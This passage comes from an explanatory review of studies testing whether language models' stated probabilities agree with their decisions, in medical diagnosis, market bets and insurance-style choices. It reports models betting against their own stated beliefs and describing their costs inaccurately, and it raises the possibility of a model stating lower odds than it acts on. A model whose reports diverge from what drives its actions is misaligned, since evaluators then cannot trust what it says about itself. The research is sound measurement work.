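The reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. Their conclusion is fair on average, but for heart disease, DeepSeek R1 left out more than the imaginary planner did.

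Choices rose strictly with the stated probability in nine combinations. In six more, the evidence was compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level as the probability rose, and in one, Llama on fever, they moved the wrong way. The results were weakest for diabetes. One reason may be that models almost always deferred in some settings, as a later study of the same tasks found. Such a model passes the independence test too easily, because an action that never varies carries no information.

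The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with each other. A model's probability that the bridge is closed, for example, should equal the average of its probabilities with and without a flood, weighted by how likely it thinks a flood is. All the models broke rules of this kind fairly often. Those that did well on the decision tests weren't reliably more consistent, so a model can apparently act on probabilities that contradict each other.

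### Bets against a market

An earlier experiment found a much larger gap. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (also cited as *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*), tested seven models on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured confidence both by asking for a probability and by reading off how likely the model was to answer "T" rather than "F". They then showed the model a market probability and asked it to bet from $100 to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

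If a model's probability q is above the market's probability m, it should bet on the event. With the logarithmic aim, the best fraction of its capital to stake is

(q − m) / (1 − m)

so a model that believes 0.6 when the market is at 0.5 should stake $20.

Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and for some, including the GPT models, bets against that side were often the majority. With the logarithmic aim, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a stake of zero would have been. Inability to calculate doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when the event was a fair coin toss. Every model except Gemma chose the right side in that case.

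The market price may explain part of the gap, because the models saw it only when they bet. Pal and colleagues write that they told the models the market was fair, but the prompt they print calls it inefficient. A model that treated the price as evidence might lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.54 and bet less. But this adjustment wouldn't move its probability past the price, so it cannot explain bets on the wrong side.

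The worked examples in the prompts are another possible cause. The printed Metaculus prompt has only one example, in which the model's probability is ten points above the market's and the right bet is on "Yes". A model that imitated it would bet on "Yes" whatever it believed. One of the two examples in the coin-toss prompt wrongly recommends staking $13.30 against an event that the model puts at 0.15 and the market at 0.25, when the formula gives $40. Each model's bets mostly fell on the same side under both aims. This is consistent with imitation, but also with the model having a steady estimate that differs from the one it stated.

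Pal and colleagues found a closer connection between models' confidence and their choices when they told the models that their answers were wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should keep the answers it is surest of. They scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 means that it always kept answers more often when its confidence was higher. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it tended to abandon the answers it was surer of. The same model could therefore look coherent in one kind of decision and incoherent in another.

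Deciding when not to answer is a similar problem. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering under heavy penalties, although their stated confidence was informative enough to use in deciding when to stop. Those models failed to act on their stated confidence, but an overconfident model might make the same losing choices while acting on what it believes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested overestimated its chance of succeeding at tasks. A tester therefore has to compare each choice with the model's own stated probability as well as with the result.

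### What the decisions imply about costs

If a stated probability is taken as the model's credence, its decisions can show what it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same four models and the same medical tasks. They described each model by three costs: c_FP for diagnosing a condition the patient doesn't have, c_FN for missing one the patient has, and c_defer for deferring. If the stated probability is p, the expected costs are

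(1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition

p × c_FN for ruling it out

c_defer for deferring

Suppose, in the van's terms, that a needless detour costs 1, driving to a closed bridge costs 4 and asking the dispatcher costs 0.5. The agent should then cross the bridge if p is below 0.125, take the ring road if p is above 0.5, and ask in between. The researchers worked backwards from the decisions to the ratios between the costs, using the exponential choice formula. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the model made the decision that each set of costs implied:

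| | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | DeepSeek R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model described | 58.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Costs fitted to its decisions | 74.6% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Fitted costs, with its stated probability added to the prompt | 100.0% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 85.0% |

When describing their utilities, models typically exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted utilities have an advantage over the described ones because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Still, descriptions this inaccurate do little to help a tester separate a model's credences from its utilities.

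The last row shows that the models can use a probability when the prompt includes one. In these trials, the researchers copied the number the model had stated elsewhere into the prompt that asked for a decision. GPT-5 with high reasoning then always made the decision that its fitted costs implied. But those costs had changed. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as though deferring had a higher cost.

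Yamin and colleagues tested this further by putting the correct probability into the prompt. If this had changed only the model's belief, they could have predicted the effect on its performance by substituting the new probability and keeping the old costs. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual effects. When the researchers also used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. So the prompt seems to have changed the model's costs as well as its belief. A tester who told the van's planner that the chance of a closure was 0.3, and inferred its costs from what it then did, might get different costs from the ones it uses on ordinary mornings.

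Prompts that specified the costs worked better. The fitted costs usually moved towards the ones in the prompt, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

The fitted costs assume that the model acts on the probability it states. The researchers showed that random errors in that probability hardly matter, since errors of about 10 percent changed the main ratios by at most 2.5 percent. A systematic distortion would matter more. If a model choosing between two diagnoses always stated twice the odds of illness it acted on, the fitted cost of a missed illness would be half its true value.

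### One threshold in eight framings

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, removed some of the uncertainty about utility by stating the payoffs in the prompt. A model has to choose whether to act on the possibility of some event. Acting needlessly costs c_FP and failing to act when the event happens costs c_FN, so acting has the lower expected cost once the model's probability reaches

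p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The researchers wrote each such decision in eight ways that share the same threshold. If the event is a closure and the costs are 100 and 500, the threshold is 1/6, and five of the framings would look like this:

| Framing | Choice on offer |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Pay 100 for cover against a loss of 600 if the bridge is closed |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 500 if the bridge is closed |
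| Contract | Pay 100 for a contract with a net profit of 500 if the bridge is closed |
| Fee | Give up a certain 100 for 600 if the bridge is closed |
| Relative costs | Act or hold, when missing a closure is five times as bad as acting needlessly |

The other three involve paying for an intervention, selling an asset and comparing the rewards for correct decisions. The prompt never states the threshold.

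The 200 cases came from 20 subjects, including loan defaults, students dropping out and machine failures. For each case, the researchers asked for the probability five times without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. They then presented the decision in a fresh context and asked for a probability and a choice together. Each case was run with five pairs of costs, eight framings and two repetitions, giving 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt. The models were three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, all small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

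This design separates two failures. The model may change its probability when payoffs are mentioned, or it may make a choice that contradicts the probability it states. Both were common. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability in the same response, and the larger models did hardly better. Mentioning payoffs also moved the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, after adjusting for random variation between answers, even though the payoffs did not affect how likely the event was.

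Some models contradicted themselves much less often when they were allowed to reason first. With reasoning, the three most consistent models contradicted themselves on 5 to 8 percent of decisions, and the others did so on 15 to 50 percent.

### What training changed

The researchers next trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier average probability with the choice that probability implied. They never trained on what had happened to the loan or the machine. The aim was to make the choice follow from the belief, whether or not the belief was accurate. One version of the examples contained only the probability and the choice, while the other also included reasoning that used the probability in the payoff calculation.

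To see whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers kept five subjects out of training altogether. They also repeated the training eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In some runs they left out a framing but kept a similar one, such as the contract when the bet was missing, and in others they removed both.

Training on short answers reduced the contradictions for every model, on both familiar and unfamiliar material. For five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on subjects seen in training. Models had more trouble with new framings, and still contradicted themselves on 16 to 43 percent of decisions when training had included no framings of the same kind.

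Training with reasoning gave the most coherent choices overall, with errors below 2 percent for three models on familiar framings. But when asked to reason about a wholly unfamiliar kind of framing, three of the six models did worse than before training. These models may have learned to handle particular payoff layouts and then applied the wrong calculation to a new one.

Keeping the probability steady as payoffs changed followed the opposite pattern. Training on short answers reduced the shift caused by payoffs to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings added at most 0.02 to that shift, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. So a planner trained on roadworks might insure and bet on them consistently, but its probability of a flood might still change with the stakes.

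In a further task, the researchers replaced one or both of the costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention takes, so that no choice was justified at any probability. Without training or reasoning, models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training on short answers, five of the six models did so in at least 93 percent. A model that chooses despite a missing cost must be assuming a value for it, and a tester who infers credences from its choices will not know that value.

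If a model's reports and choices agree after such training, that is only weak evidence of what the model believed before it, because the training produced the agreement. Narrow training may also have side effects. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, but models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow experimental purposes often did, on subjects such as AI safety and their own introspection. Those models were trained differently from the ones that learned to make coherent decisions, but a developer would have reason to check for the same problem.

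### Which gaps shrink in stronger models

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes the widest comparison across models, testing nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. It used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions, then checked how well a single hidden number could account for all 16.

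For the most capable models, the hidden number correctly predicted which of two cases had which outcome about 80 to 95 percent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. These models' answers to a single plain request for a probability gave over 90 percent of the improvement over guessing that all their other responses gave together. Weaker models did worse on both measures.

Framing effects also shrank in the stronger models. The researchers framed equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs or a bet. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to act under another framing. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown in detail, came closest to using the threshold the instructions implied. Even in the weaker models, choices in all three framings varied with the same hidden number. These models seem to have had a usable degree of belief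 but converted it into action differently depending on the wording.

It's harder to say whether the gap that Pal and colleagues found has also shrunk. Their strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older, and none of these studies repeated their market experiment on newer ones. In their results, a model's skill poorly predicted whether its bets matched its beliefs. By one measure, the better-calibrated models bet less consistently, but a correlation across seven models is weak evidence of a trend.

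When an experiment asks for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts, part of the mismatch may arise because the model forms a different opinion in each. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested this by having two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asking for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Suppose the van's planner arrives at 0.2 when asked for a probability and at 0.5 when asked for a route. It states 0.2 and takes the ring road, which looks incoherent even though each answer fits the opinion formed in that context. Predictions of a model's decisions generally improved when its reports and decisions followed the same reasoning. But differences between contexts cannot explain the small models that contradicted a probability they had stated in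 the same response.

Utility could explain some of the other mismatches. The insurance and the bet share a threshold of 1/6 only for an agent that values every unit equally. An agent that has 1,000 units, and whose utility is the square root of what it has, buys the insurance if its credence in a closure is at least 0.14, but takes the bet only at 0.19 or more. With a credence of 0.16, it would insure against a closure and refuse to bet on one. A scorer who assumed it valued every unit equally would mark one of these choices as an error, although both follow from its credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* leaves open whether reluctance to bet is irrational. When the training study's researchers asked models to reason, they also told the models to compare expected values, so some of the improvement may have come from this instruction about risk.

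Risk aversion doesn't explain why a model would bet on the side of a market that is unfavourable given its own stated probability. A risk-averse agent stakes less, or nothing, but has no reason to accept odds it considers unfavourable unless money is worth more to it under one outcome than the other. That seems unlikely when the money is imaginary. A fixed utility function also can't explain why a model's stated probability rises when someone mentions the payoffs, if the model is trying to report what it believes.

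A constant ratio between the odds an agent states and the odds its choices imply is the most ambiguous result. Suppose the van's planner states a probability of 3/17 for a closure, but its bets always imply 0.3, which is twice the stated odds. It may believe what it states and count closure-day parcels double, like the agent described earlier, or it may value parcels equally and state half the odds it believes. It would pass the independence and monotonicity tests in either case. The tester could ask it to bet on events that don't affect how much a parcel matters, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown contents. If its choices imply twice the stated odds there too, it is probably understating the odds it believes.
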